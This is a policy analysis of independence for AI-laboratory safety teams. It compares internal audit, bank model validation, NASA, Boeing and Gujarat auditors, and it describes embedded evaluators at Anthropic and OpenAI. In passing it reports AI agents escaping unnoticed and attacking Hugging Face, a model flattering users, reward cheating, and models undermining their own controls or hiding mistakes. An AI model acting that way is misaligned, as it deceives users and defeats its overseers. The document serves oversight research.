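After a year, the validators compare the forecast with what happened, which bankers call back-testing. The model predicted 200 defaults among the bank's 10,000 loans. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 14, so the number of defaults should fall between about 173 and 227 in 95% of years. The bank had 260 defaults, which is above that range.

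The cause might be a fault in the model, or a factory closure that put many borrowers out of work at once, in which case the assumption that borrowers default independently was wrong. The developers revise the model, and the bank compares both versions' forecasts with the actual defaults. The new version needs more work before it replaces the old one if it does no better. Even if it does better, the validators have to examine it because it is a material change.

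Internal auditors check that the validators did these tests properly, but don't repeat them. They also check that nobody used the model for large loans while the limit was in place.

A laboratory can copy much of this process, but back-testing is difficult. The bank can check its model against 200 or more defaults a year. A laboratory that estimates the risk of an engineered epidemic hopes never to see one, so it has to rely on indirect tests whose relation to the real danger is uncertain. It can still back-test smaller claims. For example, if its testers predict that one attempt in a thousand will get past a filter, they can check that against the logs a month after launch.

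AI models also lack the narrow purpose of a loan model. Validators can test a personal loan formula against its intended use, but people use a chatbot for almost anything. Developers can't fully explain why a large AI model gives the answers it does, although SR 26-2 accepts comparisons with other models where a theoretical explanation isn't practical.

The regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of SR 26-2 because they consider these systems "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect banks to rely on their general risk management for them. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI. So the regulators with the most experience of model validation have not yet decided how to apply it to the kind of model that AI laboratories build.

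### The case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean only the unit that reports to the board, though people often use the term for any test by a company's own staff. When a red team tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon, an internal auditor checks whether the team had the right version of the model and whether anyone acted on its report.

Schuett expects developers of the most advanced AI to benefit from internal audit in three ways. Auditors could identify risk management that doesn't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger than executives alone would, and be a contact point for whistleblowers. For example, the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the July attack could have taken the warning to an auditor with direct access to the board.

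Schuett also acknowledges that audits slow people down, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. The last limitation may be the hardest to overcome, because an experienced auditor can confirm that a biological test took place without being able to judge its quality. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention at other organisations, but found no earlier investigation of its benefits and limitations at AI developers. He calls it an "obvious first step" that might not be enough.

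Gomez and colleagues take up the practical questions. They divide the possible subjects of an audit into three levels:

- **Models.** Do the tests for dangerous abilities reflect how the model really behaves, and do the filters work? These audits give the most direct information, but they need scarce experts, can hold up a release and go out of date quickly.
- **Systems.** Can the company control who uses an unreleased model, detect misuse and respond to an incident? The controls change more slowly, and ordinary security auditors already have many of the necessary skills.
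- **Governance.** Who can approve a release, override a safety decision or take a concern to the board? These audits cost the least, last the longest and cause the least delay.

OpenAI's July incident suggests that the middle level deserves more attention than it gets. An audit of the systems might have revealed that agents could escape unnoticed, whereas an audit of the attacking model might have shown that it was good at hacking, which OpenAI was already testing.

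Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixed team, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. A fully external team might be more independent, but the company would have to share more secrets with it. They also recommend auditing some subjects more often than others. If a laboratory releases a major model every 110 days, an annual audit of its models would miss most of them, but an annual audit of who can approve a release could be enough.

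Access involves a similar compromise. Auditors learn more from code, logs and test results than from policies and organisation charts, but the same material would be valuable to a spy. The paper's options include giving auditors different levels of access, limiting how long access lasts, and having them read sensitive material in a controlled environment. These proposals are sensible, but they come from reasoning, and Gomez and colleagues do not report trying them at an AI developer.

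### Which developers have one?

In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that any AI developer's board received independent assurance about the company's governance as a whole, or about its compliance with its own safety framework. Companies did pay outsiders to test particular abilities and safeguards, and they obtained security certificates.

Some developers surely have internal auditors, because internal audit is standard at listed companies. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company are listed, and Anthropic has been since November 2026. However, an audit department that checks revenue figures doesn't necessarily check the safeguards against biological weapons.

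Most of the arrangements that laboratories have described publicly differ from internal audit. The internal criticism of Anthropic's Risk Reports goes to executives, and Google DeepMind's assurance testers examine models rather than the managers who act on the results. Both are useful second-line work, and an internal auditor could check whether they are done well.

The European Union's Code of Practice partly requires a third line. According to Gomez and colleagues, its eighth commitment obliges signatories to define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how they identify, prioritise, reduce, monitor and control systemic risks. They must report the results to the board or an equivalent body, which is responsible for oversight.

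The code lets the company choose who does the assessment and how it is organised. This is a weakness because the company could choose someone close to the safety team to assess that team. A signatory that also followed the IIA's Standards would have to choose someone with no recent responsibility for the work being assessed, and have the board approve that person's budget.

### Why audit can't replace research

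The IIA defines assurance as a statement that increases confidence in something "when compared to established criteria". An auditor therefore needs a rule, a promise or a recognised standard to compare the company's conduct with. Safety researchers, by contrast, look for failures that no rule yet covers.

Suppose a model can fail in 20 serious ways, and the laboratory knows about 12 of them and tests properly for ten. A perfect auditor would notice the two missing or badly run tests, but not the other eight failures, because nobody has identified them. The auditor could reasonably criticize the laboratory for having no good process for identifying new kinds of failure, but researchers would still have to identify them.

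OpenAI's GPT-4o update flattered users, a fault that the existing tests did not measure. An auditor might have confirmed that staff ran every required test, but it would have taken a researcher with some free time to turn the testers' unease into a test for flattery.

The auditor becomes useful again once researchers have found a failure. A red team can develop a repeatable test for it, and the company can make that test a condition of release. An auditor can then check every year that people still run the test and act on the results. Researchers are badly suited to this yearly check because they will have moved on to a new problem.

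Auditors can also protect research without doing research themselves. An auditor at OpenAI in 2023 would have found no clear rule for measuring the computing power promised to the Superalignment team, and could have told the board in the first quarter. The board might have ignored the problem, but the team wouldn't have needed an influential leader to raise it.

### Five kinds of check compared

The first three columns of the table describe practice at AI laboratories. The last two describe what US regulators and the IIA recommend or require, which a particular bank or audit department may not meet.

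| | Research team | Red team | Internal review | Bank model validation | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Usually research | Research at OpenAI; global affairs under Google's plan | Senior executives | Someone with enough standing to get faults fixed | The board, and often the chief executive for daily matters |
| Choice of questions | Fairly free, until a launch needs help | Mostly set by the next release | Set by company policy and the cases it receives | Set by each model's importance and risk | Head of audit proposes a plan and the board approves it |
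| Reserved budget | Rare; OpenAI's promise was vague | Google has promised computing power | Needs little | Bank procedures allocate resources | The board approves it |
| Access | Good if close to the developers | Depends on the developers | Mainly other people's reports | Data, design and results; sometimes less for purchased models | Unrestricted |
| Time | Open-ended, unless managers lend staff to a launch | Often ends at the launch | Often just before the launch | Generally before first use | Follows the audit plan |
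| Publication | Needs company approval | The company decides what to publish | Mostly internal | Internal | Goes to management and the board |
| Pay and dismissal | Department managers | Department managers | Executives, for most members | The 2011 guidance linked pay to the quality of reviews | The board authorises the head's appointment and removal, and has a say in pay |
| Decision rights | None | None at the four laboratories compared earlier | Advice at OpenAI; decisions at Google DeepMind | Can challenge developers and take faults higher | None over management decisions |

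Internal audit has the strongest protection in most rows of the table, though not in decision rights. The research team has some of the weakest, although it is the only one of the five whose main job is to look for failures that nobody has listed. A laboratory could protect the team better without turning researchers into auditors if the board approved the team's computing power for the year and an auditor checked every quarter how much of it the researchers had received.

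## What do other industries show about whether independence works?

The rules for auditors and bank validators are based on the assumption that independence improves checks. Researchers tested that assumption in the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors reported far more honestly after a change in who chose and paid them. A study of American banks also suggests that independence helps, although it can't fully separate the effect of powerful risk officers from the effect of a bank's own caution. The histories of NASA and Boeing show in more detail how a dependent safety team loses influence. But investigators usually study organisations after a disaster, so they don't learn how many similar organisations never had one.

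### NASA before and after Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. Foam insulation had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam.

NASA was in a hurry to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The White House and Congress were unhappy with the station's costs and were watching whether NASA could keep to a schedule. Managers received a screen saver that counted down to the date. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit another shuttle's booster. NASA kept flying and extended the deadline for studying the problem until after Columbia's launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing,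 but managers did not obtain them. Treating the foam as a danger to the crew would have meant delaying later flights, including those to the station.

The safety staff did little to stop this. They attended meetings about the flight but mostly stayed silent. NASA had created a safety office at headquarters after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but the safety staff who worked on the shuttle still depended on the shuttle programme for most of their funding. The programme was itself short of money. Warwick, who covered the investigation for FlightGlobal, reported that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s.

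The Board also found that NASA's system safety engineers were too far from mainstream engineering to influence the shuttle's design. Both sides of the argument about separating safety staff at AI laboratories can therefore cite Columbia, because NASA's safety staff needed their own money but also needed to be closer to the engineers.

The Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a Board member. Under the recommendation, which Spaceflight Now published, the authority would maintain the shuttle's technical standards, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could waive a standard. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

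The power to say what counts as an anomaly mattered in this case because shuttle managers had declined to classify the October foam strike as one, which would have required them to deal with it before the next flight. If an AI laboratory had a similar authority, the head of product could change a launch date but not the level of risk at which a launch has to wait.

NASA adopted much of this and then changed it. In 2003 it founded the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose engineers run their own tests and analyses of risky projects. By 2005 it had made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, with named engineers in charge of the standards for particular systems. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved much of this authority to the engineering departments of NASA's research and flight centres. Those departments still have a separate chain of command from the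 programme managers, but they work closely with the programmes, so the authority is less distant from them than before.

It is hard to tell whether the reforms made the shuttle safer. NASA flew it 22 more times before retiring it in 2011 and lost none. But it had lost only two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is (1 − 2/113)²², or about two-thirds, so a clean record was likely even if the reforms had achieved nothing. NASA had also reorganised its safety work after the Challenger accident, and it then flew 87 safe flights before losing Columbia.

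### Boeing's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees inspect aircraft and approve designs on its behalf, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing's ODA unit has more than 1,000 people, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* (2024). These employees know the aircraft well and can see problems early, which is also the argument for putting safety researchers among an AI model's developers. But Boeing pays them, and their findings can cost it money.

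Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. A US House committee investigated and published its final report in 2020. The committee obtained a 2016 survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who replied perceived possible undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

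The committee also learned that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and had found the result catastrophic. Some of the delegated employees knew about the test, but the FAA did not. The survey can't show that pressure kept those employees quiet. Independence alone might not have helped, since an inspector with no ties to Boeing may never have heard of the test.

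In 2020 Congress strengthened the FAA's control over delegated employees and ordered a review by outside experts. The panel began work in March 2023. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, which came out in February 2024, drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents. By then Boeing had restructured the unit's management. The panel found that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide whom Boeing lays off first.

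Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the panel found a wider "disconnect" between senior managers and workers over safety. Boeing's written procedures matched international standards, but they were complicated and kept changing, and many employees didn't understand their role in them. An auditor who read only the procedures would probably have thought well of the company.

Boeing employees gave an aviation safety panel examples of retaliation. Some brought up safety concerns and then did not get a raise they had expected, The Seattle Times reported. Others said that managers treated them differently and sometimes reassigned them, according to CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024). A missed raise is hard to challenge because a manager can nearly always give another reason for it. Moving a red team to a different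 executive therefore achieves little if its old managers still influence its pay.

Boeing said that it strictly prohibits retaliation. The panel had good access to the company, and its account is believable, but it assessed the opportunities for retaliation and did not count how often retaliation happened before and after the restructuring. It also reviewed only Boeing, so its findings can't show whether employees at a manufacturer with a different structure are less afraid.

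The panel gave Boeing six months to produce a plan, and FAA head Mike Whitaker cut this to 90 days, according to a statement to the Senate Commerce Committee. In a September 2024 notice, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA's share matters because the panel had found that both the agency and Boeing sometimes overruled the delegated employees.

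After the crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and it later did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. This could produce better evidence than any of the inquiries. If both groups record the faults they find, a large difference between the weeks would suggest that one group is more lenient, unless Boeing saves its doubtful aircraft for its own weeks.

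### Banks with powerful risk officers

Banks allow a statistical comparison because there are many of them and their losses are public. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They gave each bank a score for every year from 1994 to 2009, based on six facts:

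- whether it had a chief risk officer, someone whose only job was to manage risk across the whole bank
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

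They then compared each score with the bank's tail risk in the following year, defined as the average loss on its shares during the worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. That loss averaged 4.7%. Banks with scores one standard deviation higher had 5.4% lower tail risk, equivalent to a loss of about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. When the researchers compared each bank with itself in other years, tail risk was 13.2% lower for the same difference in score, equivalent to a loss of about 4.1%. Banks with high scores in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

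The effect on tail risk is modest and could be due to the banks' own caution, since a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had lower scores in later years and did not raise them more than other banks did, as if each bank's attitude to risk hardly changed.

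Comparing each bank with itself removes differences that stay constant, such as a lasting culture of caution, but not those that change over time. For example, a frightened board might sell risky assets and promote the risk officer in the same year. To address this, the researchers predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. One board's fear shouldn't affect what other banks did, so the predicted part of the score should be free of that influence. The score was still linked to lower tail risk under this method.

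This argument works only if banks of similar size shared nothing else that affected their later risk. That is doubtful, since they tend to be in similar businesses, and a 1999 law that let banks enter new lines of business probably affected large and small banks differently. Ellul and Yerramilli write that both explanations are probably important and very hard to separate.

The score also measures the risk officer's standing in the bank more than their separation from the business. It leaves out the risk officer's reporting line and relies heavily on rank and pay, which are closer to the influence that bank regulators look for in effective challenge. During the crisis, lower tail risk was mainly associated with the board committee's experience and how often it met. In about 69% of the yearly observations, no independent director on that committee had worked in finance. The result is therefore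 better evidence for having an experienced board committee that meets often than for putting the risk officer at any particular place on the organisation chart.

OpenAI's merged structure would be hard to score. Mia Glaese is senior enough, but she wouldn't count as a chief risk officer because she also runs research. Saachi Jain, who reports to her, would be a better match, though she probably has less standing.

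Investors gave banks little reason to improve their risk management scores. Banks with high scores had higher share returns in the crisis years, but Ellul and Yerramilli found no such link in other years. If AI companies are similar, shareholders may see no benefit from a strong safety team until something goes badly wrong, and competition alone won't lead companies to build one.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

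Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the factories at random and made four changes for them:

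1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more.

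The other factories kept the old system, which worked badly. They paid auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably didn't take them. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of the factories were above the legal limit. When the engineers measured the same chimneys, they found that 59% of the factories were above it. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of the readings.

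The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the factories they were randomly assigned to, so better auditors don't explain the change. This is the most useful finding for AI laboratories because it suggests that a tester's honesty depends a good deal on who can hire and pay the tester next year.

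The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. The size of that fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for much of it. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

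Nearly all of the drop in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, where the regulator was ready to act on honest reports. The regulator was lenient with small violations but often threatened to close a factory that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off its electricity. About one in ten of the factories had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the experiment.

This experiment is much stronger evidence than the bank study because it used random assignment, but it has limits. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the factories assigned to the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But all of those factories' auditors became eligible for it at once, so there was no comparison group with only the other three changes. About 30% of the factories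 filed no audit in a given year, though the share was similar in both groups. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

The old system already had several safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for a false report. They also couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The Chartered IIA recommends rotation, among other measures, to keep auditors objective, but it didn't help much in Gujarat while factories still chose their next auditor.

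### From factories to AI laboratories

A laboratory could copy most of the Gujarat system inside the company.

| In Gujarat | At a laboratory | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Someone outside research and product delivery assigns testers to models by lot | Only two or three people may understand a particular risk |
| Flat pay from a central fund | The board approves the testers' pay and computing budget for the year | The money still comes from the company |
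| Surprise repeats of a fifth of readings | A second team repeats a fifth of the tests | Honest testers can get different results |
| Higher pay for accuracy | Higher pay for results that the second team can reproduce | Testers may prefer easy tests to important ones |

The surprise repeats look like the best value. If a tester skews five results and each has a one-in-five chance of being repeated, the second team has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of repeating at least one. The laboratory pays to repeat only a fifth of the testing. The pay bonus is more doubtful, because it would bring back the incentive to neglect work that is hard to measure.

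Repeating a test is more informative in Gujarat than in AI because Gujarat has a settled standard. The legal limit for dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings. AI testers don't yet have a comparable limit or comparable equipment. For example, METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating. If a second team at a laboratory gets a different result, the first tester may have been dishonest, or the second team may have written better prompts. The laboratory would first have to agree on the method, for example through pre-registration.

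The other industries also knew more about how they could fail. NASA had seen foam fall off its tanks for years, and Gujarat's auditors had a list of pollutants to measure. In both cases, somebody knew what to look for and had a reason not to report it or act on it. Independence is a good remedy for that problem, but it helps much less with a failure that nobody has thought of. This evidence therefore supports protecting red teams and evaluators more directly than it supports protecting exploratory research. The case for freeing researchers from deadlines has to rely more on the multitask theory and on what happened at FAIR and Superalignment.

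AI expertise is also harder to find outside the companies. Gujarat's engineering colleges could repeat an auditor's measurements without depending on the factories. The people who best understand a new AI model usually work for its developer, and independent specialists may lack access to it, though embedded evaluators are meant to reduce this problem. Boeing is a closer comparison because the FAA relies on the company's employees for their knowledge of the aircraft, but the panel found that the unit was losing experienced people. An independent inspector who lacks experience could let as many faults through as one who is afraid to report them.

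Factories in Gujarat responded to honest audits because they expected penalties from a regulator that could cut off their electricity. AI laboratories can't count on having such a regulator, so more honest testing may not change a laboratory's models unless its board, its customers or a court penalizes it for ignoring the results. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could lead to such a penalty, but only after the harm has occurred.

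AI companies are also harder to compare than banks. Suppose six of the twelve companies in METR's comparison have independent safety teams and six don't, and that independence cuts a company's yearly chance of a serious incident from 20% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need nearly 200 company-years of data for each group, which six companies would take about 33 years to produce. The companies would also have to keep the same structure throughout, but OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams several times since 2024.

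## Can outside evaluators supply the missing independence?

A safety team that moves to another department has a new boss but still works for the same company. An embedded evaluator works inside a laboratory, with access to its internal systems, but for an outside organisation, so nobody at the laboratory decides their pay or promotion. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and by the end of November both had announced agreements, on quite different terms.

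OpenAI has let other organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged external tests in areas including deception, hacking and long autonomous tasks. But testers who can only put questions to a model can't see how the company trained it or whether somebody inside had already noticed a fault. An evaluator embedded in the company might find out, if allowed to read its records and talk to its staff.

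### The promises of September

Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and committed Anthropic to accepting them. He wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Both phrases appear in a Reuters report published by The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman went further and promised "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

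On 22 September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix a fault before the assessor publishes it. Computer security researchers usually allow time for repairs too, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But the delay needs a fixed limit, or a slow repair can postpone a report indefinitely.

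More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for outside evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access to the laboratories and protection from retaliation.

### The argument over publication

The companies' positions earlier in the negotiations were quite different from these promises. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that a report would reveal trade secrets, or that an evaluator would take them to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. METR later made agreements with both companies, which it could not have done if the bar had covered whole organisations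 as well as individuals.

Anthropic told Reuters that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

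Both replies still leave the company a good deal of control, because the evidence for a risk may itself be a trade secret. Suppose evaluators find that a model has become better at hiding its mistakes and trace this to a new training method. The company can reasonably redact the method, since rivals would copy it. The published report would then state an alarming conclusion without its evidence, and the company could call it unsupported. The evaluators' right to explain how a redaction affected their argument is therefore nearly as important as their right to publish.

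### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted content.

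METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

- **First tier.** Evaluators carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second tier.** They receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- **Third tier.** They have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the second tier.

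SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the current review. A trial period makes sense for a company that is handing over dangerous information, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to write a gentle first report, because the company will read it before deciding whether to grant those rights.

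Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all the information behind its safety decisions because some of it could help criminals or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that information and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR nearly meets that standard. According to its website, it doesn't accept payment for assessing risks, but companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for its research and engineering.

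The exclusion of model architecture could cause trouble. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had worried about designs that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. If Anthropic adopted such a design, METR might notice that the model's written reasoning had become less informative, but it couldn't examine the design to find out why. It would have to ask Anthropic, and might then have to leave the answer out of its report.

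Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who are rotated, while METR's staff could spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Krell sells security services, but his point about staffing is sound. More fundamentally, Anthropic granted METR's access voluntarily and could presumably end it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

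### Four evaluators at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which test or study AI models, and with Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for scope, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and the period before publication.

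Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on later models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) breaks this down into whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The team will have about 100 person-weeks, two and a half times what the hypothetical red team has before a launch.

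OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable, according to *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch article. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for bad behaviour, including any that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than METR's October proposal, which called for a broad survey of such behaviour. The two have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet agreed on the scope.

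Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI runs on trained models for faults such as deception and manipulation. Its staff have six weeks from early December and can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can also read selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce promises to list every request it makes for more access, along with OpenAI's answer.

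Goodfire's work is less clearly an assessment. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help repair unwanted behaviour, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Under the Three Lines Model, this is mostly first-line work, and someone else should check the results. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that it looks a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

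| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Code, data and model versions for agreed claims and periods | Model versions and records from one training run | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Choice of questions | METR, on risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed questions | METR, within the agreed run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
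| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Unclear | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Non-public information; no public results on internal-only models |
| Payment | None | Unclear | None | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
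| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |

Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. This is a serious restriction because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on experimental models. If Transluce found a similar danger in December, the public wouldn't learn of it from the report unless a released model had the same fault. But the Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee without going through OpenAI's executives, which few of the company's own testers appear able to do.

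### What an employee says in private

Interviews are useful because employees know where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that they "help you find your blind spots". If someone outside the approved list approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI's rules require the team to involve the company before any substantive conversation.

Apollo also can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week during training. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's logs and publish what it found. If those logs were outside its agreed access, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it couldn't publish the account.

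There is a decent argument for attestation, because one engineer's memory can be wrong and a false accusation in a public report is hard to withdraw. But the company under examination shouldn't be the only one who can confirm facts that embarrass it. If OpenAI's managers decline to confirm a fact, the Safety and Security Committee could decide instead.

The list of approved employees probably does more harm than the attestation rule. Suppose five employees know about the monitor, and each has a 30% chance of telling an evaluator in confidence. The chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the company has to know about the conversation first, each might be only 5% likely to speak, and the chance falls to 23%. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's employees have good reason to be careful, because the company had dismissed three researchers only weeks earlier after a dispute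 partly about their contact with outsiders.

Anthropic's employees have less reason to worry about talking to METR, because the company encourages them to share information outside the excluded categories.

### Is the access "employee-like"?

Critics quickly said that OpenAI's pilot fell short of Altman's promise. Von Arx noted that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors examine and gives each of them different terms. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, said that embedded auditing needs real employee-like access and that hiring evaluators for a specific job isn't enough. According to Boise State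 Public Radio, he called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said the company would share what it learned so that the industry could develop good practice. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

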